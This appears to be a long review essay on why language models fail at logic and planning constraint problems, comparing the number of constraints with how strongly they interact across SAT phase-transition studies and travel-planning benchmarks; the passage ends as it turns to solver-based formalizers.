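Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, turned logic formulas into puzzles about a shared menu. Each diner has three wishes and is happy if at least one of them comes true. In one puzzle, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. He is happy if the menu includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. Ada likes pie and dislikes burgers and ravioli. With one letter per dish (V for ravioli), their wishes become

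$$(N \lor R \lor \lnot P) \land (P \lor \lnot B \lor \lnot V),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each item in a clause is a literal.

Five dishes allow 2⁵ = 32 menus. Jay rejects the four that have pie but neither nachos nor ratatouille. Ada rejects the four that have burgers and ravioli but no pie. The other 24 suit both diners, so the formula is satisfiable, meaning at least one assignment of true and false makes every clause true.

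Each dish is a decision, and each diner is a constraint with a scope of three and a tightness of one eighth. Adding a diner adds a constraint without changing the scope or tightness of any constraint. The constraints can also interact. For example, leaving out pie makes Jay happy, but then the menu can't include both burgers and ravioli.

### Why the hardest formulas are in the middle

Clause density is the number of clauses $m$ divided by the number of variables $n$:

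$$\alpha = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Large random formulas with three literals per clause switch abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at a density of about 4.27 clauses per variable. This density corresponds to about 0.82 on Gent and colleagues' measure of constrainedness (κ), within the range where random problems usually make this switch.

A typical solver sets one variable, works out what follows and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. For example, if two literals in a clause are false, the third must be true. With few clauses, many assignments work and almost any sequence of choices leads to one. With very many clauses, each choice quickly forces others, so contradictions appear early and the solver can discard large groups of assignments. Near the threshold, there are few solutions or none, but a bad choice may not produce a contradiction until much later.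 The solver's rules of thumb stop helping, and it has to search almost exhaustively.

A formula with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments, and each clause rules out an eighth of them, so the average number of solutions with m clauses is 1,024 × (7/8)ᵐ. That average falls from 269 with 10 clauses to about 3 with 43 and 0.3 with 60.

### What the two explanations predict

Up to the threshold, adding clauses makes the search harder, so a fall in accuracy could be due to either the number of constraints or the difficulty of the search. Past the threshold, adding clauses makes the search easier, so accuracy should keep falling if the number of constraints causes failure, but recover if the difficulty of the search does.

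However, the correct answer also changes at the threshold. The table shows how two strategies that involve no reasoning would score if a model only had to say whether a solution exists.

| | Few clauses | Near the threshold | Many clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | almost always "yes" | "yes" or "no" about equally | almost always "no" |
| Accuracy if count drives failure | high | lower | lowest |
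| Accuracy if search difficulty drives failure | high | low | high |
| Accuracy of always answering "yes" | about 100% | about 50% | about 0% |
| Accuracy of answering "no" whenever the list is long | about 100% | about 50% | about 100% |

A model that always answers "yes" would produce the curve that the count hypothesis predicts, and a model that judges by length would produce the solver's curve. The curve's shape is therefore informative only if we can rule out both strategies.

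Search difficulty also differs from coupling. With ten variables, 10 random clauses link about half of all pairs of variables in the constraint graph, and 43 clauses link about 95%. Adding clauses past the threshold hardly changes the graph, which is already nearly complete, but it reduces the solver's work. A recovery in model accuracy past the threshold would therefore be evidence against the simplest version of the count hypothesis, but it would not show that failures follow graph density.

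### Accuracy before, near and past the threshold

Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on about 6,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and 110 clauses. In one task, the model had to say whether a solution existed. In the other, it had to find a solution, or answer "no" if there was none.

On the second task, GPT-4 did well at low densities, fell to about 10% near the threshold and recovered at high densities. The other five models did not recover. GPT-4 did slightly better on the yes-or-no task, with the same dip. Taken at face value, GPT-4's results support the search-difficulty hypothesis, and the other models' results support the count hypothesis.

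The figure of 10% is surprisingly low, because a model that always answered "no" would score 50% on either task when half of the formulas have no solution. GPT-4 probably proposed assignments for most of the formulas that had no solution, so its errors included failing to recognise unsolvable formulas as well as failing to solve others.

A follow-up, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The formulas again had at most 10 variables. When asked to find an assignment, all five models did worst near the threshold, where the accuracy of the first four fell to about 10%. R1's accuracy also dipped there, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

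These results count against a simple overload explanation, in which a 110-clause formula should be harder than a 43-clause one. For formulas with two literals per clause, the threshold is at a density of only 1, which with ten variables means 10 clauses instead of 43. The ordinary models' performance also dipped around this threshold, so the dip moved with the threshold instead of staying at a fixed number of clauses. R1 solved nearly all of the two-literal formulas.

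But the correct answer switches from "yes" to "no" at the lower threshold too. Hazra and colleagues point out that a model may simply associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas. Below the threshold, it could find a satisfying assignment with little search because there are so many. Above the threshold, it could answer "no" because the input is long. Accuracy would then dip and recover without any solver-like search.

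R1's written reasoning is better evidence that search difficulty matters. R1 tried assignments, found contradictions and went back to earlier choices, whereas GPT-4o made choices in sequence without revising them. R1 also wrote more in the hard region, which would not be expected if its effort depended only on the length of the problem.

R1's mistakes fit both explanations. It sometimes overlooked a clause, for example by considering only 47 of 48, which becomes more likely as the list grows. At other times it backtracked but kept treating an abandoned choice as if it still applied, a mistake that can occur only when the search reaches a dead end. It also sometimes gave up before trying every possibility.

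Hazra and colleagues also compared satisfiable formulas by the share of assignments that satisfied them. The ordinary models did better when the share was higher, both near the threshold and away from it. But the formulas also varied in size, so this comparison does not isolate the scarcity of solutions. At a density of 4, a satisfiable formula with three variables has 12 clauses and at least one solution among its eight assignments. A ten-variable formula at the same density has 40 clauses and may have only one solution among 1,024 assignments. Formulas with a larger share of solutions therefore tend to be shorter. R1's accuracy did not vary with the share, so at these sizes neither scarcity nor length seems to have made much difference to it when a solution existed.

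### What happens when one edit changes the answer?

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested larger formulas and found that most models' accuracy did not recover at high densities. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and o1, random formulas with 75 variables and 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable, or roughly 260 to 410 clauses in total. Most models were right nearly every time about whether a solution existed at the lowest density, but most were almost always wrong at densities of 5 and above. GPT-5 and o1 remained substantially more accurate than the rest.

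The count hypothesis predicts this curve, but most models answered "satisfiable" at every density, so their accuracy fell when the correct answer changed to "unsatisfiable". The same bias may explain why five of the six models in the 2024 study did not recover, since they were worse than GPT-4 at recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

To remove this advantage from guessing, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of formulas. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable by reversing one literal, replacing a literal's variable or deleting a clause. A model scored only if it was right about both formulas. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy on the individual formulas but a pair score of zero, while flipping a coin gives a pair score of 25%. Length and density are almost no help, because the two formulas differ by at most one clause.

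Most models had high pair scores on the smallest formulas. With 25 variables, models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%, worse than random guessing, although their ordinary accuracy was still about 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but the second figure is rough because only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished.

A pair score will usually be lower than ordinary accuracy, even if the model isn't guessing, because it requires two correct answers. On a set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had 77% accuracy and a pair score of 60%. If its two answers were independent, both would be correct about 59% of the time (0.77²), so the gap doesn't necessarily show that ordinary accuracy overstates reasoning ability, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The scores below 25% are stronger evidence that a model's answers are biased.

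The matched pairs cast doubt on earlier accuracy figures, especially where the correct answer is "no". A correct "no" may be a guess, whereas a correct assignment shows that the model found a solution. Nearly all the correct answers past the threshold are "no", and the two hypotheses make different predictions only there. The recovery in accuracy that Hazra and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence for search difficulty than it first appears.

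The pairs do not settle the question either. Their densities ranged only from 3.5 to 4.0, so they show what happens as formulas grow but not past the threshold. At these densities, a formula with 10 variables has 35 to 40 clauses, and one with 50 variables has 175 to 200. The longer formulas also have far more possible assignments to search, so both hypotheses predict the fall in pair scores.

GPT-5 remained highly consistent on two-literal pairs with 50 variables, which fast exact methods can solve. This suggests that the number of variables alone did not cause its failures on three-literal formulas. But the comparison probably doesn't hold the number of clauses fixed, because two-literal formulas become unsatisfiable at much lower clause densities.

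Zhang and colleagues also converted the three-literal formulas into a graph problem called vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of points can touch every line. The conversion preserves the correct answer, but GPT-5's pair score with 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. In the textbook version, each clause becomes six lines, so the problem also gets longer. The drop could be due to the unfamiliar form or to the larger number of stated constraints.

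GPT-5 is the newest model in these studies, and later models may handle larger formulas. An experiment that compares formulas with the same density but different structure would not rely on the shape of the curve.

### Does travel planning have a hard middle?

*TravelEval* reports a pattern in travel planning that resembles the solver's curve. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that models adapt poorly at medium difficulty and perform effectively only when constraints are few or many. If this were the same effect, it would suggest that models fail where valid plans are hard to find rather than where requests are longest.

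*TravelEval* has 1,150 requests for trips of two to seven days between Chinese cities. Easy requests give only basic facts such as the dates, budget and number of travellers. Medium requests add preferences in one or two categories, such as food or accommodation. Hard requests have preferences in three or four categories, at least one exclusion, such as no museums, and sometimes a deliberately tight budget. The levels therefore differ in the number of preferences, the kind of constraint and how tight the budget is.

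Much of the evidence for a hard middle comes from a measure called budget efficiency:

$$\text{budget efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i S_i M_i}{U}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the rating of attraction $i$, $M_i$ measures how well the planned visit length suits it, and $U$ is the total cost of the trip. For most models, efficiency fell from easy to medium requests and then rose on hard ones. Spending was lowest on hard requests, and a plan that visits the same attractions for half the money scores twice as high, so the rise may reflect cheaper trips even if the models handled the constraints no better.

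A small test of Claude Code, an agent that can use tools to look up information, shows how misleading this measure can be:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans within budget | 65% | 81% | 28% |
| Plans that met cuisine preferences | 100% | 61% | 18% |
| Budget efficiency | 11.6 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The agent's efficiency was highest on hard requests, where it exceeded the budget in 72% of plans. It kept to the budget most often on medium requests, the opposite of what we would expect if those were the hardest to solve. Its success with cuisine preferences fell at each level of difficulty, although it scored 100% on easy requests only because they included no preferences. The models without tools also met preferences less often as requests got harder.

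A more careful comparison uses 50 trips, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. The cities, dates, travellers and budget stay the same, and only the preferences and exclusions change. Some models do worse on the medium versions than on the easy or hard ones. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to reason in repeated steps, 2% of the attractions in its easy plans did not exist, compared with 18% in medium plans and 10% in hard ones. Its score for spending time at highly rated attractions fell from 0.63 to 0.39 and then rose to 0.52. GPT-5's scores on the same measure rose from 0.78 to 0.84 to 0.86.

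Chen and colleagues attribute the dip to "cognitive overload", in which accumulating constraints and long written reasoning clutter the model's context. That could explain why scores fall from easy to medium requests, but not why they recover on hard requests, which have even more constraints. The measures that dip also reflect the plan's quality and accuracy more than whether it obeys the traveller's constraints.

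The resemblance to the solver's curve is therefore superficial. Heavily constrained formulas are easier for a solver because it can quickly prove they have no solution. The travel planner has to produce an itinerary at every level, so early contradictions don't help it. Hard requests also add exclusions and sometimes tighten the budget, which should leave fewer valid plans than medium requests. *TravelEval* does not report how many valid plans remain at each level, and without those numbers there is no reason to think the medium requests are near a threshold.

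## With the number of constraints held fixed, does their arrangement change accuracy?

Adding a clause to a random logic formula lengthens the text and also changes how hard the formula is to solve. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) kept the number of clauses per variable almost constant and compared two arrangements that differ in which variables the clauses link. One arrangement is far harder for conventional solvers. If language models fail because constraints interact, that arrangement should also be harder for them.

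### Parity rules on a ladder and an expander

The formulas are about parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. Each formula is like a network of towns joined by roads, where each road is open or closed. Each town has a rule that the number of open roads reaching it must be odd, or must be even. Every open road counts towards two towns, so the towns' totals always add up to an even number. If an odd number of towns require an odd total, no choice of open roads can satisfy every rule.

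Suppose three towns, A, B and C, are all connected to each other, and each must have an odd number of open roads. Opening the road from A to B satisfies both of those towns but leaves C with none. Opening the road from A to C as well satisfies C but gives A two. Any two of the rules can hold together, but not all three. In larger connected networks too, dropping any one rule makes the rest satisfiable, so the contradiction involves every rule.

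Here the roads are the decisions and the towns are the constraints, the reverse of the constraint graphs described earlier. A rule about three roads becomes four clauses, each forbidding one wrong combination. The models received only these clauses, written with numbered variables. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that such a formula contains no explicit sign that its small clauses combine into parity rules.

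Verma built the formulas on two kinds of network, ladders and expanders. A ladder has two parallel rows of towns joined by rungs. A planner can work along it from one end, and only two roads connect the finished part to the rest, which is why its treewidth is 2. An expander is so well connected that any division into two large groups cuts many roads, so the planner has to keep track of many undecided roads. In the type of logic these solvers use, the shortest proof that no solution exists grows exponentially with the size of an expander but only polynomially with the size of a ladder.

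The expander and the ladder are closely but not exactly matched. With 12 towns, both have 12 parity rules, but an expander has 18 roads and 48 clauses (2.67 clauses per road), while a ladder has 16 roads and 40 clauses (2.5 per road) because its four corner towns have only two roads each. The ladder is therefore a little shorter, so both the count and the coupling hypotheses predict that models should do better on it.

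To confirm that the arrangement affects solvers, Verma counted conflicts, the contradictions that the solver Glucose ran into while searching. With about 60 variables, expanders caused 51 times as many conflicts on average as ladders. Expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

### Opposite results in different models

Three models had to determine whether each of 240 formulas had a solution. The formulas were 60 ladders, 60 expanders and 60 of each of two random kinds. None of the models was at the frontier when the study appeared in July 2026.

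| Type of formula | Has a solution? | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 clauses per variable | yes | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder | no | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | no | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, 6 clauses per variable | no | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder minus expander, in points (before rounding) | | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher on ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Verma concludes that what is hard for a solver is not necessarily hard for a language model.

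However, large effects in opposite directions for Llama 3.3 (p = 0.015) and Llama 4 (p < 0.001) offset each other in the average. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, so the arrangement, or something that changed with it, did affect these models' answers.

The models were also tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy on larger ones approaches zero, so they never faced the 51-fold difference. At 12 to 24 variables, expanders caused only 3.3 to 3.6 times as many conflicts as ladders. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the coupling differs greatly.

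Another weakness is that none of the ladders or expanders had a solution, so accuracy on them measures only how often a model answered "no". Llama 4 answered "yes" for nearly every random formula, whether or not it had a solution. If the look of an expander made the model answer "yes" slightly less often, its accuracy would rise without any better reasoning. Five of the six ladder and expander scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

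Matched pairs, like those Zhang and colleagues used, would expose such a bias. Changing one town's rule from odd to even makes any of these formulas solvable without changing the formula's size.

Missing answers also affect the scores. Mistral Large 3 gave no usable verdict on 29% of all formulas, and each of these counted as wrong. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 78%, so Verma left it out of the main results. Including it would have raised the average gap only to 2.5 points.

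The amount of reasoning did not match how hard the formulas were for the solver either. In Hazra and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 had written more on the hardest random formulas. But Nemotron 3 Ultra, another reasoning model, wrote less on expanders than on ladders, with medians of 8,385 and 9,998 tokens (word fragments). With larger formulas and twice the token limit, it wrote more on expanders, but that difference could be due to chance.

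### Renaming and reordering the same constraints

Some of the differences in accuracy between formulas may come from how they are written. Verma tested this with pigeonhole formulas, which encode the problem of giving each item its own place when there is one place too few. The smallest has four items and three places, so it is the same problem as the earlier block of four mutually exclusive activities with three time slots, which had no valid schedule.

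The test used five base formulas, with three to seven places. Each had one standard version and 15 altered ones, with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled. These changes affect neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was right about all five standard versions but only 7% of the altered ones. Llama 4 was right about none of the standard versions and 7% of the altered ones.

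Llama 3.3 may have matched the standard form to a textbook example of an unsolvable problem. To check, Verma gave it solvable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas. It wrongly classified 19% of them as unsolvable, compared with 2% of random formulas with the same density and number of variables. That suggests some pattern matching, but the effect is much smaller than the 93-point fall. The fall itself is less certain than its size suggests because it was measured on only five base formulas.

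The effect is still several times larger than the gaps between ladders and expanders. Verma ran the renaming test only on pigeonhole formulas, so we don't know how much of those gaps would remain if the ladders and expanders were shuffled in the same way.

Renaming can lower accuracy in planning too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested a model on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. They gradually renamed the terms that describe the blocks' positions, while keeping every possible move and optimal plan the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all were replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or not allowed in the current state.

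The two tests remove different kinds of help. A model can use the meaning of a term such as "on the table" to work out how blocks behave, whereas the number of a logic variable has no meaning. In both tests, accuracy changed while the constraints and their coupling stayed the same, so an experiment on coupling needs several wordings of each problem.

### Why equal clause counts can be misleading

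In *Beyond Clause Count*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Jiang and Cai (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion from Verma. They also used parity formulas, but found that families of formulas built on different networks could differ substantially in difficulty even with the same number of clauses. They take this as evidence that the number of clauses and variables does not fully explain how models perform.

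But matching the number of clauses doesn't match everything else. Verma notes that the number of variables, the length of the text and the width of the clauses all varied between these families. Parity rules make this hard to avoid, because a rule about $k$ roads requires $2^{k-1}$ clauses with $k$ literals each. For example, 64 clauses can express either of these networks:

| | Three roads per town | Four roads per town |
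|---|---|---|
| Parity rules | 16 | 8 |
| Roads to decide | 24 | 16 |
| Clauses | 64 | 64 |
| Literals in the text | 192 | 256 |

The two networks have the same number of clauses, but one has twice as many rules and the other needs a third more text. If a model did better on one, the cause could be the arrangement, the number of rules or the amount of text.

The two studies are less opposed than they seem, since both found that formulas with similar clause counts can produce quite different accuracy. Verma found that a solver's ranking did not predict which formulas would be harder for each model. Jiang and Cai found that overall accuracy often did not reveal a strong bias toward one of the two answers, a problem that also makes the ladder results hard to interpret.

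### Formulas that require an assignment

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested models on formulas with two literals per clause. This task comes closer to planning because models had to supply a solution as well as a verdict. The researchers wrote each clause as a sentence, such as "room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark", and a program checked the model's assignment against every clause. They chose two literals because a computer can solve such formulas in linear time, so failures can't be blamed on an inherently difficult search.

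They generated several families of formulas, three of which always have a solution:

- Forced choices: pairs of clauses settle some rooms individually. For example, "room 1 is lit or room 2 is lit" and "room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark" together force room 1 to be lit. The other clauses all favour the same setting, so giving every remaining room that setting works.
- Bridge: one group of rooms has only clauses of the form "lit or lit", and another has only "dark or dark". Lighting the first group and darkening the second satisfies everything except a single clause that links the groups.
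- Ties: pairs of clauses require two rooms to match or to differ. Choosing a setting for one room therefore settles every room tied to it.

The table averages the published results for all seven models, which have between 14 and 120 billion parameters. Each score is the share of formulas for which a model gave a valid assignment.

| Family | 20 clauses | 50 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | 93% | 82% |
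| Bridge | 87% | 55% |
| Ties | 39% | 3% |

Within each column, the formulas have the same number of clauses (give or take one), and every clause has a scope of two and forbids a quarter of combinations. If only the number of constraints mattered, each column would show roughly the same score throughout. Instead, the scores differ widely, and all seven models rank the families in the same order at 50 clauses. (The paper's text calls the bridge family the easiest at this size, but its table of results shows otherwise.)

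This ranking fits the coupling hypothesis. Deciding each room separately works for nearly all of the forced-choice formula and fails at only one clause of the bridge formula. In the tie formula, every clause makes one room's setting depend on another's.

Adding clauses also lowered accuracy, much more so when the constraints were strongly coupled. Going from 20 to 50 clauses reduced the models' successes by about an eighth with forced choices, but by more than nine tenths with ties.

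Answer length does not explain why the models did better on bridges than on ties, because the bridge answers were longer. At 50 clauses, a bridge formula has about 50 rooms and a tied formula has about 37. However, valid assignments are rare in tied formulas. A random assignment satisfies all 25 ties about once in 34 million attempts, compared with once in 1.8 million if the 50 clauses were independent.

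The results do not fit every measure of coupling. In a tied formula, each dependent room connects to a single free room, so the constraint graph has no loops and its treewidth is 1, the lowest possible for a graph with any lines. A solver would set the free rooms and work out the rest immediately. The models may have struggled partly with the sentences themselves, since they had to combine two "or" statements to see that two rooms must match.

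### Changing the structure within a family

Es-sebbani and colleagues also varied the structure within each family while keeping the number of clauses the same. The table includes another family, in which a chain of implications leads to a contradiction, so the correct answer is "no solution". Several effects appear only in charts, so the table gives their direction and p-value instead of an exact size.

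| Family and clauses | What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ties, 20 | More free rooms | Much lower (p = 0.001) |
| Forced choices, 75 | More forced rooms | About 10 points lower from none to all |
| Forced choices, 75 | More clauses per remaining room | Up to 20 points higher for the weakest model |
| Bridge, 75 | More equal groups | Lowest near an even split (p = 0.03) |
| Bridge, 75 | More rooms | Highest with few rooms, then lower, with some recovery in large models (p = 0.003) |
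| Bridge, 75 | Position of the linking clause | No clear effect (p = 0.22) |
| Contradiction, 75 | More equal halves of the chain | Lower (p = 0.007), but not at other sizes |

The 20-point effect is uncertain, because the text and the table of significance tests disagree about whether it is significant at 75 clauses.

Stronger coupling sometimes made the formulas easier. A tied formula with 20 clauses always has ten dependent rooms, so each free room determines five others on average if there are two free rooms, but only one or two if there are eight. The models did better with fewer free rooms, where each choice affected more of the others, although random settings would succeed once in 1,024 attempts in both cases.

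The bridge formulas show a similar pattern. In the study, 75 clauses could apply to 30, 75 or 120 rooms. The constraint graph has a density of up to 17% with 30 rooms and about 1% with 120. The models did best on the formulas with few rooms, although those had the densest graphs.

When one choice settles many others, fewer decisions remain, so coupling can reduce the work for a model that works out the consequences. In both comparisons, however, the less coupled formulas also had more rooms and so required longer answers. The results are evidence against the idea that a denser graph is always harder, but they don't show that coupling itself helps.

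### Adding constraints that don't interact

Es-sebbani and colleagues compared the count and coupling hypotheses more directly by adding filler clauses about new rooms that had no connection to the original ones. Each new room appeared only as lit or only as dark, so a model could satisfy every filler clause by setting each new room the way the text mentioned it. The filler increased the number of clauses without adding any coupling that mattered.

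Adding filler reduced accuracy on all three solvable families. This supports the count hypothesis, since the filler left the original problem unchanged. The comparison for ties also supports the coupling hypothesis, since a 50-clause formula with 20 clauses of ties and 30 of filler could be easier than one made up entirely of ties. Few of these differences were significant at the middle difficulty setting alone, but they were significant when the researchers combined three settings.

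Repeating a problem had a similar effect. The researchers copied 50 forced-choice clauses and renamed the rooms in the copy, so the two halves did not interact. Models did worse on the doubled formula than on the original 50 clauses, and about as badly as on 100 distinct clauses. The models' written reasoning rarely showed any sign that they had noticed the repetition.

Shuffling the clauses also affected performance, hurting it on forced-choice formulas but helping with ties. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that placing related clauses together had led models to commit too early to a mistaken view of the structure.

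When the sentences followed a fixed pattern, accuracy was similar whether the clauses were about lit rooms, open doors or party guests. When a language model rewrote each clause as a short passage in a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. In a separate check, 95% of the passages expressed the right clause at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated or replaced the others. The stories made the clauses harder to extract, but they also made the text much longer, so style alone doesn't explain the fall.

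### What carries over to planning

No planning benchmark found so far fixes the number of constraints and systematically varies how strongly they interact. *LexiCon* lets researchers choose the number of constraints, but not the strength of their interaction. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. This is the same problem as assigning activities to time slots when some of them can't share a slot. The benchmark raises density by adding connections, and each connection is another constraint.

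Accuracy can differ sharply between two ordering puzzles with identical clues. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven golfers and six clues. Amy finishes last, Ana third from last and Eve third, while Eli finishes ahead of Dan, Dan ahead of Ada, and Ada ahead of Mel. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answered without extended reasoning, was right all ten times when asked who finished last and wrong all ten times when asked who finished second to last.

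A model can answer the question about last place from one clue, but it has to combine all six to find out who came second to last. The fixed clues leave places 1, 2, 4 and 6 for Eli, Dan, Ada and Mel in that order, so the answer is Mel. The two questions differ in how many constraints the model has to use together. A planner can't rely on a single constraint in this way, because a complete plan has to satisfy all of them.

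Hong and colleagues also used features of the constraint graph to predict which problems four models, including GPT-6 Luna, would answer correctly. Across seven reasoning benchmarks, their best predictor scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for the best method that did not use the graph. The features include both the graph's size and its arrangement, so these scores don't show how much the arrangement contributes by itself.

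Verdicts on whether a solution exists are also a poor guide to how well models plan. On tied formulas with 50 clauses, gpt-oss-120b correctly classified the formulas as solvable every time, but it gave a valid solution only 8% of the time. *BANGLAPLAN* found a similar gap in planning tasks. Qwen3.5-27B's share of correct plans fell from 92% on easy requests to 60% on hard ones, while its score for detecting impossible requests fell only from 96% to 90%. With reasoning turned off, its planning score fell from 37% to 7%, but its detection score rose from 54% to 67%.

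The valid assignments in the two-literal study are therefore more relevant to planning than Verma's verdicts. But the task leaves out much of what makes real planning difficult, since each room has only two settings and there are no durations to add or budgets to share. The models tested were all open-weight, with at most 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

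## Does removing the interaction restore performance?

An experimenter can keep the constraints the same and let software handle their interactions. If models fail because they can't combine constraints, this should raise the success rate. If they fail because the list is long, the software should help only to the extent that it also gives the model less to read, remember or write. Two kinds of system allow this test, one that divides the plan among several models and coordinates them, and one that has the model describe the task to a solver.

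### One planner per day and a shared ledger

*HiMAP-Travel* gives each day of a trip to a separate planner. A coordinator first chooses the cities and suggests how much to spend each day. Up to three day planners then work at once, without seeing one another's notes. A shared ledger, which is ordinary software, checks each day's choices before they become final and rejects any that would exceed the total budget, repeat a restaurant or attraction, or mix incompatible forms of transport. If a planner can't complete its day, it reports the problem and the coordinator tries different cities or another route. The coordinator and the day planners are the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with different prompts.

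The baseline is DeepTravel, in which a single agent plans the days in order. Both systems used the same model, tools and training requests. On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, the divided system produced fully valid plans 52.7% of the time and the sequential one 44.0%. The gap in budget satisfaction on five-day trips was much wider:

| | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential planner | 98% | 76% | 42% |
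| Divided planner | 99% | 95% | 91% |

*HiMAP-Travel* attributes the sequential planner's decline to "constraint drift", meaning that the planner attends less to the budget as search results and notes accumulate. That explanation concerns the length of the text, not coupling. But a planner with a perfect memory could show the same decline if the measure compares spending so far with the total budget. Such a measure can only fall, because earlier spending still counts on later days. A traveller with $1,500 who spends $320 a day is within budget for four days and over it on the fifth.

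The size of the decline is also uncertain. About a third of the trips last five days, so if 58% of those went over budget, over-budget five-day trips alone would make up about a fifth of all trips. But the paper's breakdown of failures puts the sequential planner's budget violations at only 12.5%.

The finding that 62% of budget failures came from overspending in the first two days also comes from that breakdown, but it is unclear which system it describes. The sample came from 473 failed test requests, which matches the divided system's failure rate (the sequential planner failed about 560). But early overspending accounts for 44% of the divided system's reported budget violations and 66% of the sequential planner's, so the 62% is closer to the sequential planner's figure. If it describes the divided system, early overspending remained common among that system's budget failures even though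 a coordinator suggested daily amounts.

### Are shorter prompts enough?

Dividing a trip among planners gives each one less to read, so the improvement could come from shorter prompts instead of better coordination. Tests that removed one part of the system at a time help separate these two explanations. The table shows how many plans were fully valid on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests.

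| Version | Fully valid plans |
|---|---|
| Sequential planner | 45.6% |
| Divided planner without the ledger | 43.2% |
| Divided planner without the coordinator | 39.8% |
| Divided planner without reports back to the coordinator | 48.9% |
| Full divided planner | 52.8% |

Without the ledger, each day planner still had its own short prompt, but the system did no better than the sequential planner. The share of plans with repeated restaurants rose from 8% to 34%. Shorter prompts alone were therefore not enough. They may still have helped, with the benefit offset by the loss of information that a sequential planner has. A planner that isn't given Monday's dinner has no way to avoid repeating it on Tuesday.

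Removing the coordinator but keeping the ledger hurt performance even more, and budget violations rose from 4% to 28%. On tight budgets, the day planners chose New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles 41% of the time, compared with 8% when the coordinator chose the cities. This fits the coupling hypothesis, because the choice of city constrains every later purchase. A ledger can reject a purchase that breaks the budget, but not one that stays within the budget and leaves too little for later purchases, as in the earlier example of three items with a cap of 150.

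The large rise in budget violations is odd, since the ledger is supposed to make overspending impossible. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the full system meets the budget, 71% in one table and 95% in another, so small differences between versions deserve little weight.

The results by difficulty fit the coupling hypothesis less well. The divided system led the sequential one by about 11 percentage points on easy and medium requests but only 3 on hard ones, where coordination should matter most because there are more days, cities and preferences. The sequential planner's score on hard requests had a standard deviation of 12 points across training runs, so the true lead there could be larger or smaller.

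### Dividing a trip by subject

Yuan and colleagues' system, Behavior Forest, divides a trip by subject instead of by day. Transport, accommodation, meals and attractions each have a behaviour tree, a structure that controls which decisions the model makes and in what order. At each step, the model considers only the local constraints relevant to that decision and generates several candidates, which the system ranks. A coordination mechanism then checks whether the four partial plans fit together, mainly by comparing their total cost with the budget. If they don't, it records the failed combination and returns to the trees for new candidates.

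With the model DeepSeek-V3, Behavior Forest produced fully valid plans for 91.7% of TravelPlanner's validation requests, compared with 1.7% when the same model was prompted directly. Without the coordination mechanism, Behavior Forest still succeeded on 75.6% of requests.

Most of the improvement therefore came before any check across subjects. We would expect this if local choices are enough to solve most TravelPlanner requests, as *WorldTravel* claims. Coupling may still have mattered, because some of it lies within a subject, as with the rule against repeating a restaurant. Splitting the constraints also may not have produced the whole improvement, since the system generates and ranks several candidates. Choosing among those candidates at random reduced success to 77.8%, almost as large a drop as removing coordination.

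Prompt length is again difficult to isolate. Behavior Forest used 3,210 input tokens in total, compared with 768 for direct prompting, but spread them over many smaller decisions. Yuan and colleagues also ran a version that handled the four subjects one after another, which took 428 seconds instead of 122. They reported no success rate for it, so we can't tell whether working in parallel improved the plans or only produced them faster.

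### Translation errors and search errors

Using a solver removes the interaction from the language model's work more completely. The model, called a formalizer, translates the task into a formal language instead of writing the plan itself, and the solver searches for a plan that satisfies all the constraints together.

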